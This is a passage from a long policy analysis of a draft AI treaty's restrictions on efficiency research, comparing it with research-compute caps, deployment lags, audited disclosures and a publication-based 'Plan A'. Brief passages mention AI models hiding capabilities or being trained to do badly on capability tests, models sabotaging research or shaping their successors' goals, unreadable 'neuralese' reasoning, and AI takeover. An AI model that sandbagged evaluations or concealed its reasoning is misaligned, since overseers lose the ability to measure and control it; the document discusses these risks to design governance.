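There is little evidence that such jumps are common. Most of the changes Gundlach and colleagues tested saved little compute, and the transformer's advantage depended on scale, so a similar invention might help developers less if they had to stay under a cap. A research ban would make jumps rarer but not smaller, and a single group working in secret could still produce one.

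The third reason is new approaches to AI. Scher and colleagues expect that a different approach might need far less compute than today's methods. They mention brain-inspired AI, fast genetic algorithms, and the older practice of writing a program's rules by hand. Their main argument that better methods exist is that people learn from much less data than current models do.

This is the most speculative of the three reasons, since none of these approaches yet competes with large neural networks. But a compute cap would also help least here, because the draft defines a training run as a process that optimizes an AI's parameters. A system that programmers built by writing rules might have no training run, so the cap wouldn't apply to it however capable it became.

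### What Article VIII covers

Article VIII begins with a general test, restricting only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine verification. It then lists four categories.

| Category | What it covers | The drafters' concern |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Improvements for general-purpose AI that would "significantly" increase capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the compute needed | Better methods loosen the cap |
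| Distributed and evasive training | Ways to develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and methods "specifically optimized to evade" the compute thresholds | Inspectors rely on finding large clusters |
| Chip fabrication | Advances in making AI-relevant chips or their components | New ways to make chips could produce some that nobody tracks |
| Chip design | Faster or more efficient AI chips | A data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide |

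Most efficiency research falls under the first category. Better chips don't change how many operations a training run takes, but they let a developer do those operations faster or with less equipment. The second category is hard to apply because every efficiency gain lets a developer do more below the thresholds. To decide whether a method was "specifically optimized to evade" the thresholds, officials would have to judge what its inventors intended.

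Paragraph 2 permits and encourages research on particular applications, including medical diagnostics, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots built for specific tasks, as long as the work does not advance general cognitive capabilities.

Paragraph 3 divides restricted research into two classes, controlled and prohibited. Scientists may continue controlled research while their government monitors it and makes it available for international review. Governments must neither conduct prohibited research nor allow anyone in their jurisdiction to do so. A Research Controls division within the agreement's technical body assigns each activity to a class, but the draft contains no criteria for doing so. It also doesn't specify how scientists should treat a new line of work that the division hasn't classified yet.

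Paragraph 4 forbids states from helping with prohibited research in other ways. They may not fund, host, supervise, teach, or publish it, or supply controlled chips and tools for it. The list is long because research can be spread across borders. The drafters give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Without this paragraph, each government might claim the violation had happened somewhere else.

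The draft's ban on teaching and publishing lacks a cut-off date and needs one. Textbooks already explain the transformer and many other methods that greatly reduced training compute. The drafters presumably don't want to outlaw those books, but a university lawyer would want that stated in the text.

Under paragraph 5, every state has a representative in the Research Controls division. The division answers researchers' questions, interprets the categories and can redraw them as AI changes. The Director-General's thirty-day emergency power covers the categories as well as the cap.

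A drafting slip makes the normal procedure less certain. Paragraph 5 lets the technical body change the categories through the process in Article III. But Article III lists the articles whose technical definitions the body may propose to change, and Article VIII is not among them. A similar list in Article XIV also omits it. A state that disliked a new restriction could argue that the restriction required a formal amendment.

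Article XII allows states, as a last resort, to use cyberattacks or military force against anyone working toward superintelligence in violation of the agreement, and it lists Article VIII among the relevant provisions. Two governments that disagreed about whether a method saved "dramatically" more compute could therefore disagree about whether one of them had a right to attack.

### The technique whitelist

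In addition to Article VIII's restrictions on discovering new methods, the whitelist limits any training run above 10^22 FLOP to techniques that the technical body has approved. The US and Chinese inspectors who must approve each run check its code against the list. If they find an unlisted method, they can stop the run and treat the code as evidence that someone did restricted research.

With the list, inspectors avoid the hardest judgement in Article VIII. They only need to check whether a new optimizer is on the list, not estimate whether it saves 5 percent of the compute or 50 percent. A deadlock between the United States and China also does less harm, because developers can't use a new technique in monitored runs until the two countries agree to approve it, whereas better algorithms loosen the cap if they can't agree to lower it.

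Scher thinks this kind of review is especially valuable against secret projects. A group might develop a new method on a few hidden chips but need a large cluster to benefit fully from it. Nearly all large clusters would be monitored, so the group would have to show its method to inspectors or do without the cluster.

The whitelist doesn't apply below 10^22 FLOP, where developers may train without any oversight. Its value also depends on how specifically the technical body describes each technique. An entry that reads only "transformers" might cover hundreds of future variants, but if entries specify every detail, developers will need permission for routine engineering.

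Some large gains, such as Chinchilla's better balance between model size and amount of training text, involve no new technique. An inspector with a whitelist of approved methods might have found nothing to object to. To catch such an improvement, the whitelist would also have to limit how developers combine approved methods.

### The earlier version and Miotti's alternative

The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has an earlier version of the MIRI text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its article on research is much broader than the later version's, and the differences show what the drafters tried to fix.

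| | Website version | Later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any improvement to frontier methods that raises capabilities or the efficiency of developing, deploying or using AI | Only "significant" gains in capability or "dramatic" savings in compute |
| Distributed training | All distributed methods, and any training method optimized for consumer hardware | Methods that would enable superintelligence outside monitored facilities or evade the thresholds |
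| Approaches beyond machine learning | All research | Research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification |
| Particular applications | No exemption in the research article | Exempt unless the work advances general capabilities |
| Technique whitelist | None | Applies above 10^22 FLOP |
| Lasting changes to the categories | Majority vote of a 15-member council | Approval by the technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes |

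The later paper also replaces "banned" with "prohibited". It requires developers to include all training data in their reports on monitored runs, whereas the website version required all the code, with supervised access to the data.

The broad version would be easier to apply, because officials would know that it covered any more efficient training method, however small the improvement. But it would also restrict a great deal of harmless work. Making a language model answer more quickly would count as improving the efficiency of AI "use", and work on an unusual route-planning program might count as exploring an approach beyond machine learning. The later version protects more of this research by basing restrictions on how much a method would help, which is often impossible to know in advance.

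Article I of Miotti's treaty defines "algorithmic improvement" as any advance that reduces the compute, data, time or cost of developing advanced AI, or that improves its capabilities. This definition is broader than the MIRI draft's first category because it has no qualifier like "dramatically" and explicitly includes savings in data.

However, the treaty never uses the term again. Article III mentions "algorithmic progress" as a reason to revise the compute thresholds, but none of the articles prohibits the research behind it. Scientists could publish a method that made training ten times more efficient, and states would discuss a lower cap at their next yearly meeting. Article XI allows countries to adopt stricter rules of their own. The treaty therefore interferes much less with science and depends far more on governments lowering the cap in time.

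### Five test cases

#### A new optimizer for general models

Suppose a university group invents an optimizer that trains language models with half the usual compute. This research clearly falls within the first category of Article VIII, but the draft doesn't specify whether a factor of two is "dramatic". If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, a twofold gain equals about seven and a half months of ordinary progress.

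The drafters probably want to prohibit it, since they write in their commentary that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. But the article's wording is narrower, and a scientist facing prosecution would rely on that.

The experiments might also need very little compute. Barnett estimates that the experiments behind AdamW, a widely used optimizer, would take 46 minutes on 16 H100s. Article IV lets anyone do training runs of that size without permission, but Article VIII sets no minimum size for the research it bans. A group could therefore carry out a legal training run as part of an illegal research project.

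#### Better data filtering

A filter that removes repetitive or badly written text can make training more efficient without changing the model's design. In Patel and Han's small training runs, newer data saved more compute than newer training recipes did.

The MIRI draft almost settles this case. Article II defines "methods used to create frontier models" to include data curation and data generation. The website version uses that phrase in Article VIII, which covers research. The later paper keeps the definition but replaces the phrase in Article VIII with "methods for training general-purpose AI systems", which is undefined. A filter that made general models much stronger for the same compute would probably still fall under the ban, but the earlier wording was clearer.

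Developers use data filters to make training more efficient, but also to remove child abuse images, private information or instructions for making weapons. The same software can do both, since it scores each document and discards those that score badly. Controlled status would suit it better than prohibition, because reviewers could approve a filter for removing such material and refuse it for improving efficiency.

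Scher acknowledges that improvements in data may be hard to define in an agreement. He suggests limiting how much AI-generated text developers may use, which models may write it, or which subjects the data may cover. These rules would be easier to apply because an inspector could examine the training data without predicting how much a new filter would help. But they would not cover improvements that came from choosing better human writing.

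#### A medical imaging model

A model that finds tumours in scans is the easiest case. Article VIII exempts medical diagnosis, and Article IV lets the technical body authorize unusually large training runs for medical technology. A hospital could train such a model and publish the results.

The answer may change if the team invents a new network design along the way. Researchers introduced U-Net in 2015 to mark out structures in biomedical images, and it later became a standard part of AI image generators. Residual connections, which let information skip over layers of a network, came from work on image recognition the same year and are now part of the transformer.

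Under the draft, the tumour detector would be lawful, but the new design might lose the exemption if it also improved general-purpose models. Research Controls could let the hospital use the design but restrict work on other uses. That might be a sensible compromise, but the design would be hard to keep secret once the hospital published it.

#### Interpretability work that also speeds up training

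Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, often to find out whether it is safe. Suppose a team discovers that half of a network's layers do nothing useful early in training. The finding helps explain how the model learns, and it also lets developers skip a lot of computation.

Article VIII has no exemption for safety research. Article IV allows carve-outs for safety evaluations, but they concern the size and approval of training runs. If the saving is large enough, the team's work meets the definition of restricted research, whatever the team intended.

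The most reasonable classification is controlled research. Reviewers could then let the team continue and decide what to do with the part that speeds up training. But they would have no rule for weighing the benefit to safety against the harm to the cap. The two parts might also be inseparable, because explaining how the model learns also explains how to train it faster.

#### Faster matrix multiplication

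Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. This means the number of operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n^2.25 when n is very large, compared with n^3 for the method students learn. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since re-proved it. The November paper added the proof that no method can have a lower exponent, and included a formal version of the result in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

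The exponent leaves out a constant multiplier, which may be enormous. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, n^3 is a thousand times larger than n^2.25, so the new method will be slower at this size if its constant is more than a thousand times that of the ordinary method. Some earlier methods with record exponents had constants so large that nobody could use them. AI chips also have circuits designed for ordinary multiplication. The exponent alone therefore doesn't show that AI training will get cheaper, and the 2026 result probably has no practical effect on training yet.

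The paper is pure mathematics, so it should fall outside Article VIII. It doesn't improve a training method in any usable way, and the proof that nobody can do better doesn't save compute. But if an engineer later found a version that worked well on real chips, that version could fall under the first category. The paper would then look like an essential step toward a prohibited method, and mathematicians around the world would already have read it.

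### Where the wording fails

The words "significantly" and "dramatically" are hard to apply in several of these cases. Small improvements can also add up to a large one. If ten teams each develop a method that saves 20 percent of the compute, and the effects multiply, the methods together make training 9.3 times more efficient, even though any one team may not have done anything dramatic.

A drafter could define the ban with a number instead of adjectives. For example, the agreement could prohibit any method that reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss by more than 10 percent. That would be clearer, but the reduction may depend on the size of the training run, so a method could fall below the threshold in a small run and exceed it in a large one.

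The whitelist makes this harder to resolve, because measuring how much a new method saves at 10^24 FLOP requires testing it near that scale, and runs above 10^22 FLOP can only use methods on the list. The technical body would have to extrapolate from small tests or have the power to authorize secret larger ones, which would create the knowledge that the agreement was meant to prevent.

Readers of the draft have proposed other ways to separate narrow from general research. Researchers might have to declare a specific task, such as predicting how proteins interact, or show that their system depends on knowledge of one field. Another proposal is to ban any system that still works well when other scientists apply it to a different field. This test might have caught U-Net and residual connections, but it would also catch much of ordinary statistics, because it measures how general a method is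 rather than whether it makes dangerous AI easier to build, which is what matters for the agreement.

The draft needs an explicit rule for work that serves both safety and capability. The drafters would lift the restrictions only after scientists had made years of progress on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If the agreement prevents too much of that work, the restrictions could last longer. Drafters could allow safety research by default and require Research Controls to explain in writing why a project is too dangerous to continue. Companies would then describe more of their work as safety research, so reviewers would still have to look at what each method does.

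The draft should give more protection to scientists who make restricted discoveries by accident. Article IX requires each country to create a secure system for reporting and containing these discoveries, and to share the reports with the Research Controls division. But it sets no deadline for reporting and doesn't guarantee that a scientist who reports promptly will avoid punishment. The article also requires penalties strong enough to deter restricted research, so someone who found a better training method by accident might reasonably decide to delete the files and keep quiet.

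Scher would have high-risk organizations register their research plans in advance. If the authorities approved a plan that led to a prohibited discovery, the mistake would be theirs. But he concedes that nobody can reliably predict what research will lead to, and registration wouldn't help a mathematician or a hospital that nobody considered high-risk. A simple addition would protect anyone who stops work and reports an accidental discovery within a fixed number of days. This would remove the fear of punishment, but the scientist would still know how the method worked.

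### Objections to the ban

Critics who share the drafters' fear of superintelligence worry that a ban would slow alignment research. Alignment researchers need time, but they also benefit from compute, funding, and experiments on capable models. More capable AI systems could also do some of the research themselves. On this view, a ten-year halt with little useful research might advance alignment less than a shorter period with much better tools.

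Scher and colleagues reply that companies have published no detailed plan for automating alignment research, that early systems may be unable to solve alignment, and that more capable ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. This is a strong argument against building more powerful models in the hope that they will make themselves safe, but it doesn't address the concern that Article VIII might stop interpretability research done by humans. Some defenders of the draft expect the international body to grant exceptions to scientists who show they need them, but the text doesn't entitle those scientists to an exception.

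Another objection is that the draft leaves the main decisions to a committee. Article VIII names some categories of research, but officials would decide what counts as a material advance, whether to prohibit it, and when to change the rules. Companies and governments would constantly press them to approve profitable work. Officials might also ban harmless projects to avoid being responsible for a disaster.

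The drafters have good reason to leave the details flexible, because researchers may invent methods that no treaty could list in advance. They also rely on the US and Chinese vetoes to prevent overzealous restrictions. But the vetoes also make it hard to correct restrictions that are too broad or too narrow. Scher's 2026 study of verification still doesn't resolve the central drafting problem, which is deciding what research an agreement should restrict.

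A third difficulty is timing. The drafters thought their agreement would be sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, when existing models didn't obviously seem able to do much AI research. They warned that once a model could substantially automate this work, regulators would have to control the use of finished models as well as training. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading companies, so a ban that covered only human scientists would miss an important part of that research.

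Article VIII doesn't limit "research" to work done by people, so a company that asked an existing model to invent a better optimizer would be doing restricted research, just as if it had asked an employee. The company could run thousands of copies of that model, and each could test many ideas. The drafters would therefore need rules for running models as well as for hiring and funding people.

In Scher's example of how such rules might begin, an agreement could limit computer code to 5 percent of a new model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research ability. This would make new models less useful for finding efficient methods. It would not affect models that companies had already trained, and a developer might get a low score by hiding what its model could do.

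### Other proposals

Concern about efficiency research predates the MIRI draft. The US State Department commissioned a report on advanced AI from the company Gladstone AI, which published it in March 2024. Gladstone recommended making it illegal to train models above a compute threshold, but warned that better algorithms could eventually make it impractical to control AI by limiting compute. It suggested that a new federal agency could explore blocking the publication of research that improves algorithmic efficiency. Gladstone also conceded that this might harm the US AI industry and be unworkable.

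The suggestion is narrower than Article VIII because a company could still develop the method and use it privately. The restriction might slow the method's spread to other laboratories, but it wouldn't keep the most capable company from making stronger models with the same compute.

A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would prohibit Americans from doing AI research and development in China or with Chinese entities. It restricts who may work together rather than what they study, so an American company could still invent a much better training method at home. The bill would also hinder the joint US and Chinese supervision on which the MIRI draft depends.

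Another option is to classify the research as secret. The US government already has legal powers to restrict information about nuclear weapons and to keep some patent applications secret. The MIRI Technical Governance Team published a paper in September 2025 on the constitutional challenges that AI model licensing and research classification might face. Secrecy would also do less than a ban to keep the cap effective, because people with clearance could continue improving the methods.

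More recent proposals focus on research by AI systems. The California recommendations of November 2026 include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which could restrict an AI model's work on a more efficient successor while leaving human researchers free to pursue the same idea. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces a 2026 statement by staff at several leading AI companies, including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. They ask the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but don't propose a list of forbidden methods.

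## Limiting research compute, or publishing the research, in place of a ban

A government can slow efficiency research by limiting the computing power that companies spend on research of any kind, or by requiring them to publish their research. Neither policy requires a list of forbidden topics. With a compute limit, officials don't have to judge whether a new optimizer is "dramatically" better. Publication prevents any company from gaining a private advantage from a discovery, and it lets outsiders object to dangerous methods early. The AI Futures Project, the research group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, has proposed versions of both policies.

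A limit on research compute would also cap the total compute a company uses for experiments, which neither draft treaty does. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, spent most of their research and development (R&D) compute budgets on experiments and other development work, and only a small share on final training runs.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety work

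The group published its first detailed version, *How to pace the US frontier*, in August 2026, a week after staff at the leading companies called for tools to pace automated AI research. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that US companies spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving customers and at least 25 percent on safety research that they publish. That leaves at most 5 percent for capabilities research, which includes training new models.

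Auditors would only have to check that the company had published the results and the code, not decide which projects count as safety research. A company could still use this compute for capabilities research, but it would pay the whole cost of work that every competitor could use.

Publication could also make the safety research worse. The most useful experiments often use a company's real production code, and researchers may avoid that code if they have to publish it. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if all of it ended up helping capabilities. Companies could withhold some code, such as anything that reveals a model's design, and ask auditors to approve other exceptions. The minimum would rise to 25 percent once the rules seemed to work.

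To estimate the effect, Lifland and colleagues ran these shares through their group's forecasting model. They assumed that the rules begin when AI can fully automate software engineering, and that the published safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would. With that much spillover, 10 percent of compute effectively advances capabilities, and half of that is officially safety compute. If the spillover were twice as large, the 10 percent would rise to 15.

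*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capabilities research, using an economic model inspired partly by the August proposal. In the model, if full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research early on reduces the chance to 51 percent. The best rule that also cuts capabilities research reduces it by less than one additional percentage point.

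These results come from a simulation and depend on how soon safety research is assumed to produce benefits. A treaty drafter has a different question, which is whether moving compute to safety research would keep a training cap from loosening. In Gan's model, taking that compute from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, so the cap would loosen as fast as before. It would loosen more slowly only if the compute came from capabilities research.

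### Doing research with older models only

Lifland and colleagues also suggest letting companies use an AI model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Each round in which models help build their successors would then take at least nine months. The rule would limit how much the newest models could speed up human researchers, but it wouldn't stop those researchers from finding better methods.

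The public would usually get a new model before its developer could use it for research. The rule would also delay the use of a model able to sabotage that research or shape its successor's goals. It would have little downside if AI turned out to be less useful for research than its developers expect.

The nine-month rule allows faster progress at first than fixed compute shares do, and slower progress once models are more capable. That timing may be better. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed share adds most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, when the time is least valuable.

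Enforcing the rule means looking at what a model did and deciding whether it was AI research. A company could evade it by having a new model do the work through its public product and then bringing the results back inside, or by using a competitor's model. In the later *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a cap on research compute to be about as good as a delay or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a delay matters more later.

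### Audited disclosures and the 15 percent cap

Any of these rules fails if a company can do the forbidden work on chips that nobody is checking. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) therefore wants companies to first report how they use their compute and have outside auditors verify the reports. He argues that even a rule about training runs needs audited reports. He also warns that delaying training runs without slowing research lets unused methods pile up, which is the problem Larsen and colleagues saw with a loss limit.

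A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) combined the disclosures with a 15 percent cap on capabilities research. Dean and Larsen (2026) put a longer version on a separate website under the same title.

A company would first log every job run on its chips, recording the type of chip, the hours used and the person or customer responsible. For research jobs, the log would also link to the code and data. The company would then convert the chip hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. Work that improves capabilities would count as capabilities research even if it also made models safer.

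The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of that compute were mislabelled, 30 draws would include at least one mislabelled project 96 percent of the time. If only a fiftieth were mislabelled, the chance would be 45 percent. In either case, someone would still have to recognise the mislabelling from a short description.

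#### One company before and after

Larsen and Dean illustrate the change with an example company. The figures are rounded, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Companies also train on some of the work their models do for customers. When this is included, capabilities research's share of the compute falls from 66 percent before the change to 20 percent after it.

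Suppose the company has a million H100-equivalents. It would cut the number used for capabilities from 660,000 to 200,000 and would still have to free another 50,000 to comply with the 15 percent cap. It would also have 2.7 times as much computing power for customers and might need to lower its prices to sell it all.

#### The estimated delay

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to negotiate something stronger.

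A simple calculation gives a delay of the same order. It needs a figure for how much research slows down when compute is cut. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, supposes that 3.5 times as much compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast. If research speed is proportional to E^λ, where E is research compute, then

λ = ln 1.9 / ln 3.5 ≈ 0.51

Cutting research's share of compute from 66 to 15 percent divides research compute by 4.4, so research slows by a factor of 4.4^0.51, or about 2.1. Work that would have taken ten and a half months then takes about twenty-two and a half, a delay of one year. If the intelligence explosion were more than ten and a half months away without the cap, the cap would delay it by more than a year.

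Slowing all algorithmic progress by the same factor of 2.1 would also make a training cap last longer, according to the holding-time formula. A cap set at one-hundredth of the largest existing run would last about 9 years instead of 4.2 if progress was originally 3x a year, and 3.3 years instead of 1.5 if it was 20x a year. This gain is substantial, but smaller than a research ban would bring if it worked as its drafters hope.

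The true gain would probably be lower, because developers that are catching up depend less on experiments. Epoch AI notes that a company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which methods work and skip much of the work of finding out. A percentage cap also lets research compute grow with a company's stock of chips. If the stock doubled every year, 15 percent of it would equal 66 percent of the original stock after about two years.

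### Ways around a limit on research compute

Dean and Larsen worry most that companies will put work in the wrong category or run it on somebody else's chips. Either can happen without an outright lie, because a team may sincerely believe that its project is about safety, or a company may hire a contractor whose experiments never appear in the company's logs. Dean and Larsen propose that each company state explicitly that it does neither, and that it make its disclosures where a false statement has legal consequences, such as in its financial reports.

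They don't think the basic system could withstand serious cheating, but they argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's compute, a company that reports using 15 percent for research could be using 21 percent, or 40 percent more than the cap allows. By the formula above, its research would go about 19 percent faster than intended. A regulator could tolerate that, or set the cap at 9 percent to allow for the error.

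Disputes over how to count compute are likely. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warned that companies could exploit technical ambiguities in compute thresholds, and called for accounting rules that don't discourage companies from reducing risks. The 15 percent cap would discourage some work that reduces risks. An interpretability team that learned how to skip half a model's layers early in training could continue under Dean and Larsen's rule, but all its compute would count toward the cap, so the company would have a reason to fund something else.

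The August proposal is more lenient toward the same project, letting the team continue but requiring that its findings be published. This is better for safety research but weakens the training cap, since every developer would learn how to skip the layers. Gan's simulations also suggest that fixing the shares in advance has little downside unless safety research advances capabilities.

Small experiments are harder to limit. In the example above, 15 percent of the company's compute is 150,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 percent utilization, these chips can do about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, enough for 1,900 training runs at the treaties' cap of 10^24. By Barnett's estimate, they could repeat all the experiments in the original transformer paper in less than a second. The company could therefore test any small idea. Limiting its research compute could only slow the search through thousands of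 ideas and the testing of promising ones at scale. Barnett and Whitfill's team disagree about how much that would slow discovery.

Lifland and colleagues would also test companies' unreleased models and tighten the shares if capability rose too quickly. A company might train its models to do badly on those tests. Lifland and colleagues expect auditors to catch this by training the models further on AI research tasks and by using AI to review the company's work for signs of it.

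A government can limit research compute without waiting for a treaty, though it may need a new law. A critic replying on the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that no US statute explicitly mentions compute allocation. Acting alone also means that the US slows down while China does not. Lifland and colleagues estimate the US lead at four to eight months, but think China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped, because much of China's progress comes from American models and methods.

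Parrack is less worried about this, because the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China. American companies could match China's research compute with a fraction of their chips and use the rest for customers and security. But that advantage matters less if Chinese developers can copy the resulting methods. IFP, a think tank in Washington, would move compute out of automated AI research only once that research crossed a defined risk threshold. That would restrict research less in the meantime, but someone would have to recognise in time that the threshold had been crossed.

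### Publishing the research

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, delay superintelligence until 2040 and make AI research public. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, told Rodriguez and Cox that the plan's first principle is to buy time and its second is total research transparency.

Publishing the research depends on controlling the chips. Under the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them into data centres that both can audit. The planners expect to find 98.5 percent of existing chips.

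Some of these data centres would be allowed only to run approved models for customers. Others would do research and publish their code, designs and experimental results. Outsiders could buy time there to run their own experiments. The models' parameters would stay secret, even from the researchers, because anyone who copied them would have a finished model without training it.

Plan A would leave the choice of research topics largely free but restrict the use of the results. A company could investigate a much more efficient training method as long as it published the work, and an international consortium could then forbid anyone to use it. Officials could examine the method before deciding, whereas under the MIRI draft they would have to predict what research will lead to. But the method would already be public, so the ban would be enforceable only where inspectors could see the chips.

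The consortium would also try to get most progress from larger training runs and hold back progress from better algorithms. This is almost the reverse of a compute cap. The planners prefer it because governments can guard a data center much more easily than they can keep an idea from spreading.

#### Why the planners prefer publication to secrecy

Much of the case for publication is about incentives. Better methods are among a company's main advantages over its competitors, so it would gain much less from looking for them if it had to share them immediately. The planners give the example of neuralese, reasoning in a form that people can't read. A company may develop it because it suspects that others are doing so in secret. If all companies' research were public, it could see whether they were.

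Secrecy also makes it hard to regulate well. Officials would have to ask the companies' own staff which methods were dangerous, because few other people would know enough to answer. A METR evaluator has written on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the evaluators had to justify each question to the companies in advance, received carefully vetted answers, and for months could discuss them only within a small group.

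The evaluator argues that if research were public, outsiders could inspect it themselves. Regulators wouldn't need to write a rule for every borderline case, because experts at rival companies would notice when someone broke the spirit of a vague rule. This is an advantage over Article VIII of the MIRI draft, which relies heavily on undefined words. The evaluator also acknowledges that companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and that the United States would give up a large part of its lead over China.

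The planners also doubt that secrecy would work. They say they aren't security experts, but they guess that hidden projects could obtain about 67 percent of algorithmic progress under full publication. If researchers worked inside secure sites and released only reports that both governments had approved, the figure would still be 47 percent, because people would leave with ideas in their heads. Governments could get it down to 14 percent only by keeping the researchers on site and cutting off their communications. On these guesses, full publication would give hidden projects only about 20 percentage points more of the progress than secure sites that let researchers leave.

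### Hidden projects and small clusters

Publishing the research is safe only if dangerous training still takes enough chips for inspectors to notice. According to Astral Codex Ten, once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, the two countries can no longer make a deal that works without trust, because anyone could hide a few machines.

Suppose that, when the deal begins, a dangerous training run would take every AI chip in the world. The 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors fail to find could do that run in the same time once training became 67 times as efficient. That would take 3.8 years if efficiency improved 3x a year and 1.4 years at 20x. For ten years, the hidden chips would remain too few for such a run only if efficiency improved by no more than about 1.5x a year.

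The planners' much more detailed analysis estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to build a dangerous model. The estimate is that long only because Plan A is supposed to slow algorithmic progress. If companies kept improving their methods at close to the present rate and published each one, the plan would help the projects the planners fear most. Publication also removes the delay before a hidden project learns of a new method, so a group that would have been a year behind the leading companies would get its dangerous model a year sooner, whatever the rate of progress.

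Anthropic's disclosure about Claude's training compute has added to this worry. The tools for checking what data centres are doing also still need work, and David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting the data centres down.

The planners accept that published methods will reach hidden projects, but argue that governments can keep these projects small by tracking nearly all the chips, and that a badly regulated public industry is the greater danger. Their argument also depends on Plan A producing AI that people can trust before cheap hardware and better algorithms make hidden projects too strong. The plan is meant to do this by about 2040.

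### What happens if the deal breaks down

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson objects that Plan A would hold software back from about 2030 while the world kept building data centres. Total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, AI systems could use all of that compute to improve themselves.

The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By that estimate, a hundredfold increase would make it 25 times as fast, so an explosion in 2033 that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks. A ten-thousandfold increase would make it about 600 times as fast, so the same explosion in 2040 would take less than a day. Companies would also have published methods that the consortium had forbidden, and a state that broke the deal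 could start using them at once.

How much harm a failed deal would do depends on how dangerous an ordinary race would be. If a failed deal makes the race faster, that adds little risk in the view of someone who thinks an ordinary race would almost certainly end in disaster. But for someone who puts that risk at 10 percent and expects a shortage of compute to prevent an intelligence explosion, Plan A could make things much worse.

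Plan A proposes to address this through what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so each could quickly destroy the other's. The chips would also need regular permission from the other country to keep running. If the deal failed, both sides would fall back on smaller reserves of older chips, roughly in proportion to what they had before.

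Davidson doubts that either government would go through with it. Inspectors might need days to confirm a violation, and by then the explosion could be over. A president would also have to order the destruction of both countries' data centres, at enormous economic cost, even though the cheating side might already have copied its best model elsewhere. Unlike a nuclear standoff, in which each side is safe as long as neither attacks, the deal is safe only if each side believes that the other will respond to a violation by attacking.

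Davidson's alternative is to stop building chips and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. If the deal failed, there would be much less unused compute. Governments could also switch to building chips later, whereas nobody would want to demolish data centres they had already paid for. But efficiency research would become the main source of progress, and its results are the most likely to leak. Davidson would reduce this risk by favouring methods that a hidden project couldn't use because they only help in very large training runs.

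In a follow-up post on further work for *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project invites someone to write a version that limits capabilities mainly by limiting compute instead of algorithms, and concedes that this version would be easier to enforce. The group still sees good reasons to build more chips. With plenty of compute, companies can use safer methods that are less efficient, such as large models that reason in plain language. Davidson agrees that this is a big advantage and isn't sure which plan is safer.

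The objection is hard to dismiss given the group's own estimates. One member estimates about a 50 percent chance that an international slowdown would collapse or seriously degrade within ten years, while another estimates a 20 percent chance that a hidden project would overtake the deal. If a breakdown is that likely, the choice between the plans should depend heavily on the state of the world each would leave afterwards.

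### Ban, compute limit and publication compared

| | Research ban (MIRI draft) | Limit on research compute | Publication (Plan A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Covers even the smallest experiments, so it doesn't depend on research needing many chips | Works only if finding or testing good methods takes a lot of compute | Works only if dangerous training takes enough chips for inspectors to find |
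| Secrecy | People must not publish dangerous methods, and must contain those they find by accident | Companies may keep their methods secret from the public, but auditors must see enough to classify the work | Methods are public and only models' parameters and some data stay secret |
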